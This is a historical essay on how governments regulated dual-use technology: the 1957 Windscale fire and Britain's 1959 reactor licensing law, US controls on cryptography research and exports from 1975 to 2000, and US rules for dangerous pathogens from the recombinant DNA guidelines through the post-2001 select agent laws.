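
### The release and the milk ban

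The cloud first moved north-east in a light wind, then mostly south-east across England as the wind changed and strengthened, according to the 2024 study *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*. The most worrying substance was iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. Scientists had learned since the Green Run that iodine-131 reached children through milk.

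Nobody had set an emergency limit for iodine in milk, so the Authority's health staff worked one out over the weekend. Officials then stopped milk sales from farms in an area that grew to about 200 square miles. *Airborne Radioiodine*, a review of how iodine spreads in accidents, reports that about a month's milk from the area was destroyed, which greatly reduced the doses people received. The Authority compensated the farmers. Batten (2011) finds that newspapers and historians have given the compensation little attention.

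The shortage of instruments also made it hard to establish afterwards how much had escaped. Garland and Wakeford (2007), in *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, therefore estimated the release from environmental contamination and a new analysis of the weather. They put the iodine-131 release at 1,800 terabecquerels (nearly 49,000 curies), more than four times the highest estimate for the Green Run. According to Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007), the new work roughly doubled earlier estimates of the release and suggested several dozen more cancers.

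Those earlier estimates had also grown. Official calculations did not include polonium until 1983, after an outside researcher drew attention to it. By the late 1980s the usual estimate was about 100 fatal cancers and 90 non-fatal ones. Scientists calculate such totals by adding up small doses across a very large population and multiplying the sum by an assumed risk per unit of dose. If the risk at low doses is smaller than they assume, the number of cancers is smaller too.

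Studies of actual patients have found less harm. Some children's thyroids received a substantial dose, more than 100 milligray, but *Airborne Radioiodine* reports that follow-up to 2020 found no statistically significant increase in thyroid cancer in the most exposed group. This is good evidence against a large effect near Windscale, but it cannot rule out a small one because thyroid cancer is rare and the group was limited in size. It also cannot test the national estimate, because a hundred or so extra deaths over several decades would be undetectable among millions of cancer deaths.

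### The inquiry that Parliament did not see

On 15 October the Authority appointed Penney to lead an inquiry. His three colleagues were the deputy director of the Authority's research centre at Harwell and two professors who advised it on engineering. According to the abstract of *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, they interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits. They reported on 26 October, sixteen days after the fire was discovered.

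Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, told the Commons that he could think of nobody else with Penney's knowledge who was not directly concerned with that part of the work. In the same exchange (Hansard, 1957), the Labour MP George Brown asked for a further inquiry under someone less close to the security side of the programme. Penney did not run Windscale, but he ran the group that made bombs from its plutonium.

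On 8 November, Macmillan published a White Paper containing what he called a "less technical version" of the report. In his statement in Hansard (1957), he said the accident had happened during "a routine maintenance operation" and that there was no evidence of significant harm. When asked for an independent body to investigate future accidents, he replied that all the real experts were, one way or another, employed under the Authority.

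Macmillan also had a diplomatic reason for withholding the full report, which he did not mention to the House. In late October President Eisenhower had agreed to ask Congress to restore nuclear cooperation with Britain, and Macmillan wrote in his diary that publication might endanger this. The White Paper still admitted that the instruments were inadequate, that staff had made errors of judgement, and that weak organisation lay behind those errors. But readers could not tell what officials had removed. When an MP asked for the full report in 1986, the minister's answer in Hansard (1986) referred him to the published White Papers. The government released the full report in January 1988, under its normal thirty-year rule for records.

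Macmillan asked Alexander Fleck, chairman of the chemical company ICI, to lead three further committees, on the Authority's organisation, its health and safety arrangements, and the technical lessons of the fire. The first two reported within about three months. The Authority began strengthening its own safety branch on Fleck's advice. According to Hansard (1958), the technical committee proposed in July 1958 that the Authority carry out a Wigner release in Pile No. 2 and return it to normal operation after fitting better instruments and making other modifications. The Authority never restarted the pile.

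The Soviet government concealed a worse accident. On 29 September 1957, eleven days before workers saw the fire at Windscale, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the Urals, after its cooling system failed. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactive material. Most of it fell near the tank, but about a tenth spread over the surrounding countryside, and officials moved more than 10,000 people over the next eighteen months without telling them the real reason. No regulator, newspaper or elected opposition could question the plant's managers. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976. The CIA had reports of the accident but kept them secret until 1977, and the Soviet government acknowledged it only in 1989. Windscale had no outside inspector either, but local MPs could question the prime minister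 within three weeks of the fire.

### The Nuclear Installations Act 1959

The government announced in February 1958 that it would license and inspect reactors on land that did not belong to the Authority. The Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959 required anyone it covered to get a licence from a minister before building or operating a reactor. The minister could attach conditions on the reactor's site, design, operation and maintenance, and inspectors would check that operators complied. Parliament thus gave the state power over a reactor throughout its life but left the minister to choose the safety rules.

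The act also made operators pay for radiation damage whether or not they had been negligent. It capped their liability at £5 million for each accident, then worth about $14 million, or one-fortieth of the American cap. Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, called the British cap much more than adequate in Hansard (1958) and noted that claims from Windscale came to less than £100,000. Lord Wilmot replied for Labour that nobody could know the size of a future accident. He also objected that the bill gave victims ten years to claim, when some effects of radiation might take twenty to appear. The bill allowed thirty years by the time it reached the Commons in February 1959. Parliament would have to provide the money for damage above the cap or claims made after ten years.

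The new licensing covered the electricity boards, which were building the civil power stations, and any private owner, such as Associated Electrical Industries, which had a research reactor at Aldermaston. It did not cover the Authority, government departments, or reactors that powered ships and aircraft. Windscale, as an Authority site, therefore remained outside the system. The prime minister would tell the Authority to follow the new safety codes "so far as practicable" and to keep the licensing department informed.

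Ministers argued that the Authority's work was mainly experimental, so inspectors could supervise it only if they knew as much about the experiments as the Authority's scientists did. Mills said that the work would be delayed unless the inspectorate became much larger. This objection was serious for a new type of research reactor but weak for the Windscale piles, which had produced plutonium for seven years and caught fire during what Macmillan himself called routine maintenance. It was also weak for Calder Hall, next to Windscale, where the Authority ran reactors similar to those that the electricity boards now needed licences to build.

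The inspectorate depended on the Authority for expertise. Its first chief inspector, Major-General S. W. Joslin, had worked there (Hansard, 1959), and Fleck chaired the committee that advised ministers on nuclear safety. But the inspectors did use their powers. In the early 1970s they stopped work on reactors at Hartlepool because one inspector was not satisfied with the boilers, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The redesign took nearly eighteen months and cost the electricity board a great deal.

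The exemptions ended gradually. Fuel processing came under the law in 1970, as the government moved that work from the Authority to a new company. The Authority's remaining sites, including the burnt-out pile, followed in the 1990s, and the atomic weapons plants in 1997, forty years after the fire.

### Did the fire cause the reform?

The website History of OSH gives the usual account that the disaster led to an inquiry, a new act and a new inspectorate. The order of events supports this account. On 12 November 1957, a month after the fire, a minister told an MP that the government saw no need for a special department within the Factory Inspectorate for atomic power stations (Hansard, 1957). Three months later, after Fleck's first two reports, the government promised a licensing system. However, the minister's answer concerned only factory inspectors, so it does not prove that ministers had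 ruled out a separate body.

Britain would have needed such a law even without the fire. It announced a programme of up to twelve civil nuclear stations in 1955 and trebled the planned capacity in 1957, according to IMechE's *Atomic weapons research and nuclear power industry*. The electricity boards had no reactor safety rules of their own and relied on advice from the Authority's safety branch. Private companies also wanted reactors, and it was unclear what they would owe the victims of an accident. *UKAEA's first 50 years* states that officials had proposed an independent inspectorate before the fire, and that the fire hastened its creation.

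Some critics at the time doubted that the bill's main purpose was safety. A peer quoted in Hansard (1958) argued that the acts of 1946 and 1954 already gave ministers all the licensing powers they needed, and asked whether the bill was meant only to limit the liability of private owners. This criticism was too harsh, because the old law provided no inspectors and no regular procedure for checking a design. But the aim of limiting liability helps explain why half the bill dealt with insurance, which had little to do with Windscale.

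The exemptions are the best evidence that the fire did not determine the law's contents. A law written mainly to prevent another Windscale fire would have started with the Authority's own reactors, but this one left them to internal safety staff. The fire probably brought the law forward by a year or two and made it harder for ministers to rely only on the Authority's advice about civil stations, since the Authority had just misjudged its own reactor.

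## Encryption and fast computers, 1975 to 2000: voluntary review and export limits

Encryption, the scrambling of messages so that only the intended reader can recover them, is much harder to control than uranium or reactors because a new method may fit on a few pages of mathematics. When university researchers began publishing such methods in the 1970s, the US government had a law on arms exports but none written for civilian encryption. It also had the National Security Agency (NSA), which deciphers foreign communications and protects American ones.

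### What public-key encryption changed

An encryption key is a secret number that determines how a machine scrambles a message. Until the 1970s the sender and the reader needed the same key, so somebody had to deliver it in advance. Armies could use couriers, but a bank could not send a courier to every customer. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a key over a line that anyone could listen to.

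Suppose the strangers openly agree on the numbers 2 and 11. One secretly picks 3, works out 2³ = 8, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 8. The other secretly picks 4, works out 2⁴ = 16 and sends the remainder, 5. The first then works out 5³ = 125, and the second works out 8⁴ = 4,096. Both numbers leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so both people have the key 4, which neither sent. An eavesdropper could easily work backwards from numbers this small, but nobody knew a practical way to do it with numbers hundreds of digits long.

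In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a related system, RSA. Each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key that decrypts it. After *Scientific American* described RSA that August, MIT received 7,000 requests for the technical report, according to an article in Stanford's alumni magazine (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014).

The NSA was used to having cryptography almost to itself. Its declassified internal history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, explains that only governments had been able to gather the resources for serious work. The agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material but still regarded their technique as classified. Mathematicians at GCHQ, its British counterpart, had secretly found the same ideas a few years earlier.

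Wallerstein (1982) set out the government's fears in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, a study for the National Academy of Sciences. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA could not break, or realise how weak their existing ones were. They might also learn something that helped them break American codes. Replacing those codes would be slow, because some equipment still in use dated from soon after the Second World War and the NSA was designing machines to last until 2030.

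The NSA also had much to lose. In 1976 a panel under William Perry, a future defence secretary, told the agency that it was close to a codebreaking success comparable to those of the Second World War. According to the NSA history, another panel judged in 1979 that one of the agency's codebreaking groups was at an all-time peak, but listed public cryptography among the trends that threatened this.

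Hellman argued that weak commercial encryption itself threatened national security, because businesses increasingly depended on computers that criminals or spies could attack. Wallerstein acknowledged the same danger. The NSA, which was mainly responsible for collecting foreign secrets, therefore had to weigh what it could collect against the secrets Americans would lose.

### The Data Encryption Standard

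The first dispute was over an encryption standard that the government itself planned to publish. The National Bureau of Standards wanted a single method for federal agencies that banks and other companies could also use, and it chose a design from IBM. IBM wanted 64-bit keys, the NSA wanted 48-bit keys, and they settled on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so trying every key was 256 times harder than with 48 bits and 256 times easier than with 64.

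Diffie and Hellman campaigned for a longer key in the proposed Data Encryption Standard (DES). They estimated that a machine costing about $20 million, which an intelligence agency could afford, could find a 56-bit key within a day. Some participants at a National Bureau of Standards workshop also thought the key was too short. The bureau nevertheless adopted DES in 1977.

Critics accused the NSA of tampering with the design of the Data Encryption Standard, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence investigated in secret. Its public summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, reported that the agency had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough. In a 1979 speech, the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, called the allegation that it had weakened the standard "totally false". That denial was misleading at best, because the agency's own history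 describes bargaining over key lengths of 48 and 64 bits.

However, the rest of the design was better than the critics feared. In 1990 Shamir and another Israeli researcher, Eli Biham, published a powerful new attack on ciphers, and DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith of IBM later explained that the designers had known of the attack in 1974 and had kept it secret at the NSA's request.

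Inman has since said that the aim was to protect people and companies from their competitors, but not from a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort. The policy was coherent, but it depended on governments alone being able to afford to search for the key, and computing was getting cheaper every year.

### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was holding a conference at Cornell University that October. He warned that the institute and its authors might face prosecution under arms export rules. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Inman, who became director the day Meyer wrote the letter, denied that the agency was behind it, and a Senate committee accepted that Meyer had acted on his own.

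The threat had some basis. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that the export rules covered technical data as well as equipment. Officials had sometimes applied them to scientific meetings inside the United States, on the theory that telling a foreigner in the audience amounted to export. Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman that publication was lawful and that a prosecution might well fail on free speech grounds. He also warned that the university could defend Hellman, but that Hellman would have to serve any prison sentence himself.

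Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, were due to present papers, but the lawyer thought a professor could better withstand a long court case. Hellman recalled in SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA* that he read the papers for them while they stood silently beside him, and that he asked the audience to treat the words as theirs. The government took no action in response.

In October 1977, the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later, the Patent Office used a 1951 law to order him to keep the invention secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reason or end date and did not say how he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, officials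 withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

In December 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) covered invention secrecy, public cryptography and Restricted Data in one report. In all three areas the government was claiming control over ideas that private citizens had developed themselves.

Inman went to California to ask researchers why they cared about encryption, which he thought only governments and drug dealers bought. They told him that commercial computers would soon need protection and that the government would not provide it. He still feared that foreign governments would use their work. An internal panel gave him three options, which were to do nothing, ask Congress for new controls, or seek voluntary cooperation. He first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act, but the bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's history. Congress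 wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was wary of restricting academic freedom.

Research funding gave the NSA another form of influence. The National Science Foundation, the main federal sponsor of basic research, had agreed in 1977 to send the agency cryptography proposals for comment. According to the NSA's own history, the agency had not objected to the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA because the proposal was too general for anyone to "spot the threat". In 1980 the NSA objected to new proposals from Rivest and Adleman and offered to discuss funding them itself. Adleman feared that his work would end up classified. The foundation paid for both projects, but it made Adleman agree that if a result might need classification, he would hold it back for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it.

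### The voluntary review of 1981

With no prospect of a law, the NSA turned to prepublication review. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a nine-member group to find terms that researchers could accept. The group included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's own general counsel. It considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because the members, none of whom had sought a security clearance, had not been able to judge how much secrecy was needed.

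*Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981) described a system for reviewing cryptography research before publication. The NSA would consult technical societies about which research areas to cover and invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. It would reply promptly with any proposed cuts or delays and, as far as feasible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a five-member committee. The NSA's director would choose two of the members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three. Neither authors nor journals would have to take part or accept the outcome.

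Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge about working systems, and that the government might later use a voluntary scheme to justify a compulsory one.

By the time of Wallerstein's study the following year, the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It found security problems in two and resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. The system put little burden on researchers and gave the agency some warning of upcoming publications. But researchers had the most reason to withhold the results that the NSA would least want published. The agency itself feared that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, especially since journals were reviewing the same manuscripts at the same time.

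The scheme suited a field with a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. It also depended on an agency that understood the papers. Wallerstein doubted that other sciences met these conditions, and cryptography soon stopped meeting them. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the review lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of encryption multiplied.

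### Encryption as a munition

The government controlled products more successfully. American law divided sensitive exports into munitions, which the State Department licensed, and "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses, which the Commerce Department licensed more leniently. Encryption was classed as a munition. Sellers needed approval for each customer, which could take months, but they often sold through dealers and did not know who the final customer was. The State Department could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent product elsewhere.

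Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, argue that these rules also weakened security inside the United States. Computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. Making separate versions for home and export was expensive, especially when the two had to work together, and foreign customers could see that they were getting the inferior one. Security also works best when engineers build it in from the start, so companies often gave everyone the weaker version. Diffie was not a neutral observer, but companies did have good commercial reasons to behave this way.

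In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on faster approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. This threshold was a problem because 40-bit keys became easier to break as computers got faster.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Diffie and Landau estimate that an ordinary personal computer in 1992 could try them all in about a month. At the same speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken more than 5,000 years. But an attacker can divide the search among many machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

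In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit DES key in 56 hours. It could test about 90 billion keys a second, enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Six months later, the same machine and a network of volunteers' computers found another 56-bit key in just over 22 hours.

The NSA objected even to weak encryption because widespread use would make it harder to pick out the messages worth recording. Its equipment had only a fraction of a second to select each one. Encryption helped to identify interesting messages if few people used it, but if millions did, even with keys that the agency could break, the NSA would have had to store huge numbers of messages before knowing which ones mattered.

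### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the White House offered a different compromise, which ACM (1994), a report by a computing society, describes as a voluntary programme for telephone security. Its Clipper chip used 80-bit keys, which take about 17 million times as long to search as 56-bit keys. In return, the government would keep a copy of each chip's own key, split into halves held by two agencies. Investigators with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both halves and listen in.

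The plan reasonably sought to give the public stronger encryption without ending lawful wiretaps. But buyers had to trust the American government with their keys, and few foreign customers had any reason to do so. The serious criminals the plan was meant to catch could use other encryption. The government also kept the encryption method secret, so outside specialists could not check it properly.

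In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around Clipper's access system. Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip to investigators, and a checksum of only 16 bits protected that block from forgery. A user could try up to 65,536 values until one passed, then make calls that investigators could not decrypt with the stored keys. The government adopted Clipper as an official standard, but hardly anyone bought it.

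### Bernstein and the question of printed code

The export rules were also hard to apply to software because a program is text. Philip Zimmermann had written Pretty Good Privacy, a program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the rules allowed, and copies spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated him, but prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published the entire program as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily, and the government had not tried to stop it.

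The State Department told another engineer, Philip Karn, that he could export a textbook containing encryption programs but not a disk containing the same programs. Karn sued, and a judge in Washington dismissed the case in 1996. The government argued that it was regulating what the code could do on a computer, regardless of the ideas the code expressed.

Daniel Bernstein had more success with a similar challenge. In 1992, as a graduate student at Berkeley, he asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised. Officials classed it as a munition that needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that computer source code was speech. She then found the licensing system unconstitutional because it let officials restrain publication in advance without a firm deadline or proper review by a court.

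In May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld the district judge's ruling by two votes to one. A few months later it withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling. As in the case against *The Progressive* twenty years earlier, the government avoided a lasting decision on its power to restrict the publication of technical information.

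### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

At the end of 1996, President Clinton moved control of most encryption exports from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop systems that gave investigators access to keys. Many of the State Department's licensing staff moved too, so at first companies doubted that much would change. The Justice Department also gained a say in export decisions.

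In 1998 the administration stopped requiring the promise for 56-bit exports. Rules issued on 14 January 2000 let companies sell mass-market products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single government review.

Online commerce had made strong encryption important to business, and computer companies in Europe and Asia were ready to supply it if American ones could not. The courts might also have used the Bernstein case to take the decision on export rules away from officials altogether. The NSA itself was divided over the change. According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the agency supported looser export rules in the late 1990s, and by then the part of the agency that protects communications had quietly begun working to improve private networks.

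### Speed limits for computers

The United States used a similar threshold rule for computers, which can help a rival design nuclear weapons and aircraft or break codes. It measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which officials calculated from a machine's specifications. From 1996, officials sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell freely to Japan and most of western Europe, but could sell essentially no fast computers to countries such as Iran and Libya. The third tier had about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and its speed limit was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones.

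A fixed limit on speed covers more ordinary machines every year. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists a single Motorola G4 chip at 2,469 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), above the limit of 2,000 for military buyers in third-tier countries. Apple was selling desktop computers with that chip and ran a television advertisement showing one surrounded by tanks.

Customers could also link many small computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. It includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, one of the countries whose purchases the limit was meant to restrict. GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective.

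Presidents changed the limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, raising it nearly a thousandfold, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). On average it doubled in less than a year.

| Limit announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | What machines could do (MTOPS) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in 1993 | 195 (general limit) | no figure | GAO |
| February 1994 | 1,500 (general limit) | no figure | GAO |
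| January 1996 | Third tier: 7,000 civilian, 2,000 military | By October 1999, one Pentium III chip 1,710; eight Pentium III Xeon chips 8,983 | GAO |
| July 1999 | Third tier: 12,300 civilian; 6,500 military from January 2000 | Eight Xeon chips, expected by July 2000: 12,251 | GAO |
| February 2000 | Third tier: 20,000 civilian | Clusters: about 70,000 | GAO |
| August 2000 | Third tier: 28,000 for all buyers | Fastest mass-market chip 3,000 to 4,000; eight-chip machine, expected early 2001: 26,000 | GAO |
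| January 2001 | Third tier: 85,000 | no figure | GAO |
| January 2002 | Third tier: 190,000 | 32-chip server: close to 190,000 | GAO |

By 1999 officials were setting the export limit just above the speed of the computers they expected manufacturers to sell in large numbers. Officials therefore did not have to license ordinary office machines, but the limit no longer indicated which computers were dangerous. Congress had required the president to assess the military uses of computers newly freed from licensing. The report for August 2000 covered 22 of 172 known uses and did not describe how any of them would affect American security.

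The forecasts could also be wrong. To justify the 2002 limit, the administration named ten companies that it said would soon sell 32-chip servers. When GAO checked in May 2002, only one of them, Unisys, was making such a machine. The Commerce Department had not studied what foreign companies could supply, because industry had made its case informally. GAO's earlier report *Export Controls* had found that foreign competitors were not affecting American sales, and that third-tier countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from anyone else.

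Some officials thought the government was giving up export controls too easily. Clusters of linked computers were harder to run than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that they were not as capable as a single fast computer. The State Department replied that clusters still made the controls impractical. By then few sales needed a licence anyway. Of the 4,092 fast computers that the government approved for export to sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999, only 141 had needed one.

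The United States made the 2002 change without waiting for its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 33 countries that coordinates export controls. The partners agreed to the same figure that December, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the United States adopted it in its general rules a year later. Two decades after that, officials again used computing power as a threshold, this time for AI models.

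### What the delay was worth

Strong encryption was mathematically possible in 1977 but did not become standard in exported American software until after 2000. In the meantime, the NSA could read messages that better products might have protected. Some of that intelligence may have been very valuable, but the agency could not prove this publicly without revealing what it had read. Its critics had an easier case to make because they could show a newspaper that a key had been broken.

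It is hard to say how much the controls delayed the spread of encryption. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that encryption spread more slowly than he had expected and did less harm to intelligence than he had feared, because few buyers outside governments wanted it. The export rules probably contributed to the delay by discouraging companies from building strong encryption into products people bought for other reasons. But many users would have been slow to adopt it anyway, and those who did adopt it often made mistakes that left their messages readable.

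The NSA also lost trust. It had good reasons to stay silent about the attack that DES resisted, but its misleading account of the key length gave researchers grounds to doubt its later assurances, on which Clipper depended heavily. The agency still inducted Diffie, one of its main opponents, into its Cryptologic Hall of Honor in 2020, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the agency's history centre.

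Both Inman and Hellman later had second thoughts. Inman said that if he faced the decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could supply systems to protect private as well as government information. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of the harm that weak security outside government can cause. Hellman still thought encryption should be public, but regretted following his ego instead of trying to work out what was right. He said he understood the danger only after watching a documentary about the scientists who built the atomic bomb.

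Some of the weak encryption outlasted the rules that had produced it. The export limits had also held RSA keys to 512 bits, and software makers kept supporting these keys so that new versions of their products could communicate with old ones. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick many web browsers and servers into using 512-bit keys. By then, anyone could break such a key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing time.

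## Dangerous pathogens in the United States, 1975 to 2026: from research guidelines to security law

While the NSA was beginning to worry about university cryptographers, biologists wrote safety rules for a new technique under almost no security pressure. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons took effect in March 1975. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty but was secretly expanding its own programme, and few people in the United States knew.

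### A pause that scientists chose

The technique, recombinant DNA, joins DNA cut from one organism to DNA from another, usually inside a bacterium that then copies the combination. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He held off after a colleague objected in 1971. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses. Nobody could enforce the request, but scientists generally complied.

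About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that the most dangerous experiments should still wait and that others could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The precautions ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and included using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, which they could hardly have done if the armed forces had been funding the work.

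According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology, these recommendations became the core of the guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued in June 1976. Researchers who took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, and an institution that ignored them could lose its grants. NIH (2026) still describes compliance as a condition of award. Compliance was voluntary for companies. NIH had a mild form of dual mandate because it both funded the research and wrote its safety rules.

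Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, adopted stricter rules than the federal ones. Its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held a hearing on the evening NIH announced the guidelines, and the city threatened to ban the research if a local review board could not agree on rules. The board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn. Residents called for a biohazards committee and regular inspections, and the city council passed its ordinance in February 1977. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Issues in Science and Technology credits public participation with building the necessary trust, though Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway.

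Congress considered several bills to extend the guidelines to everyone but passed none. Meanwhile, the research began to look less dangerous. In one test, scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into a weakened strain of *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. These mice were far less likely to become infected than mice given the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines in January 1979 and had exempted most routine experiments by the early 1980s.

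NIH could do this without a new law, on the advice of a standing committee. It also helped that researchers who wanted looser rules had a reason to run the safety tests, whereas the AEC had a reason to put off testing emergency cooling because bad results could hurt the industry it was promoting. Of these cases, this one probably came closest to what Collingridge recommended. It was also an easy case, because a mouse experiment could test one of the main fears fairly quickly, and nobody thought a military rival would gain from the delay.

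The guidelines governed a technique, so they did not cover a laboratory that studied a natural pathogen without altering its DNA. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft policy published that August, proposed extending the rules to all biological hazards in medical research while reducing paperwork for low-risk work.

### The 1996 rule on transfers

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with ties to white supremacists, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria by mail from a private collection. Owning the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. That March the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, and in April a bomb had destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City. *Pathogen Security* lists both attacks, and the sect's failed attempt to spread anthrax in 1993, among the events that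 led to the new controls.

Congress responded in section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. Congress directed the health department to list dangerous pathogens and toxins, set procedures for transferring them, and require training for people who worked with them, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. The department gave the job to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). From April 1997, a laboratory had to register with CDC before sending or receiving one of these select agents, and both parties had to document the shipment.

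*Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs* notes that Section 511 stated that both the transfer and the possession of hazardous agents should be regulated. The system that followed covered only transfers. A university that had stored anthrax since the 1950s and never shipped any did not have to report it. The rule was a sensible response to Harris, who had needed a supplier, but it did not cover people who already had the bacteria.

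### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators. According to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, the letters caused 22 infections and five deaths, 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million.

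Scientists soon identified the bacteria as the Ames strain, which was used mainly in laboratories. The government had no complete list of the laboratories that had it, so investigators pieced one together from shipping records, publications and subpoenas. They eventually collected more than a thousand samples. In October 2001 Iowa State University destroyed its decades-old anthrax collection after the FBI said it had no objection. Some scientists later regretted the loss of strains that might have helped the investigation.

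A register of anthrax holders would have made this work faster. It might not have prevented the attack, because an employee of a registered laboratory could still have carried it out.

### The laws of 2001 and 2002

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, while people were still falling ill. The act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could reasonably justify. It also barred "restricted persons" from having select agents at all. This group included fugitives, illegal drug users, people whom a court had committed to a mental institution, anyone charged with or convicted of a crime that carried more than a year in prison, and most citizens of countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism.

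The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 extended regulation to the possession of dangerous pathogens. The resulting rules govern the possession, use and transfer of select agents, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* adds that a companion law gave the Department of Agriculture its own list of threats to animals and plants.

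Under these rules, a laboratory that wants to keep a listed pathogen must register it with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture and appoint an official responsible for compliance. Everyone who needs access sends fingerprints and personal details to the FBI, which searches criminal, immigration and other databases for anything that makes the applicant a restricted person. This security risk assessment must be renewed every few years. The laboratory must also have a security plan and an inventory, and inspectors may visit. Someone who knowingly keeps a listed pathogen without registering can go to prison for up to five years, and civil fines can reach $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation.

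The NIH guidelines applied only to institutions that received federal money, but the 2002 act covered private companies and universities whether or not they received it. Congress also exempted the registration records from freedom of information requests so that thieves could not use them to find out who kept anthrax, which meant that people living near a laboratory could not use them either.

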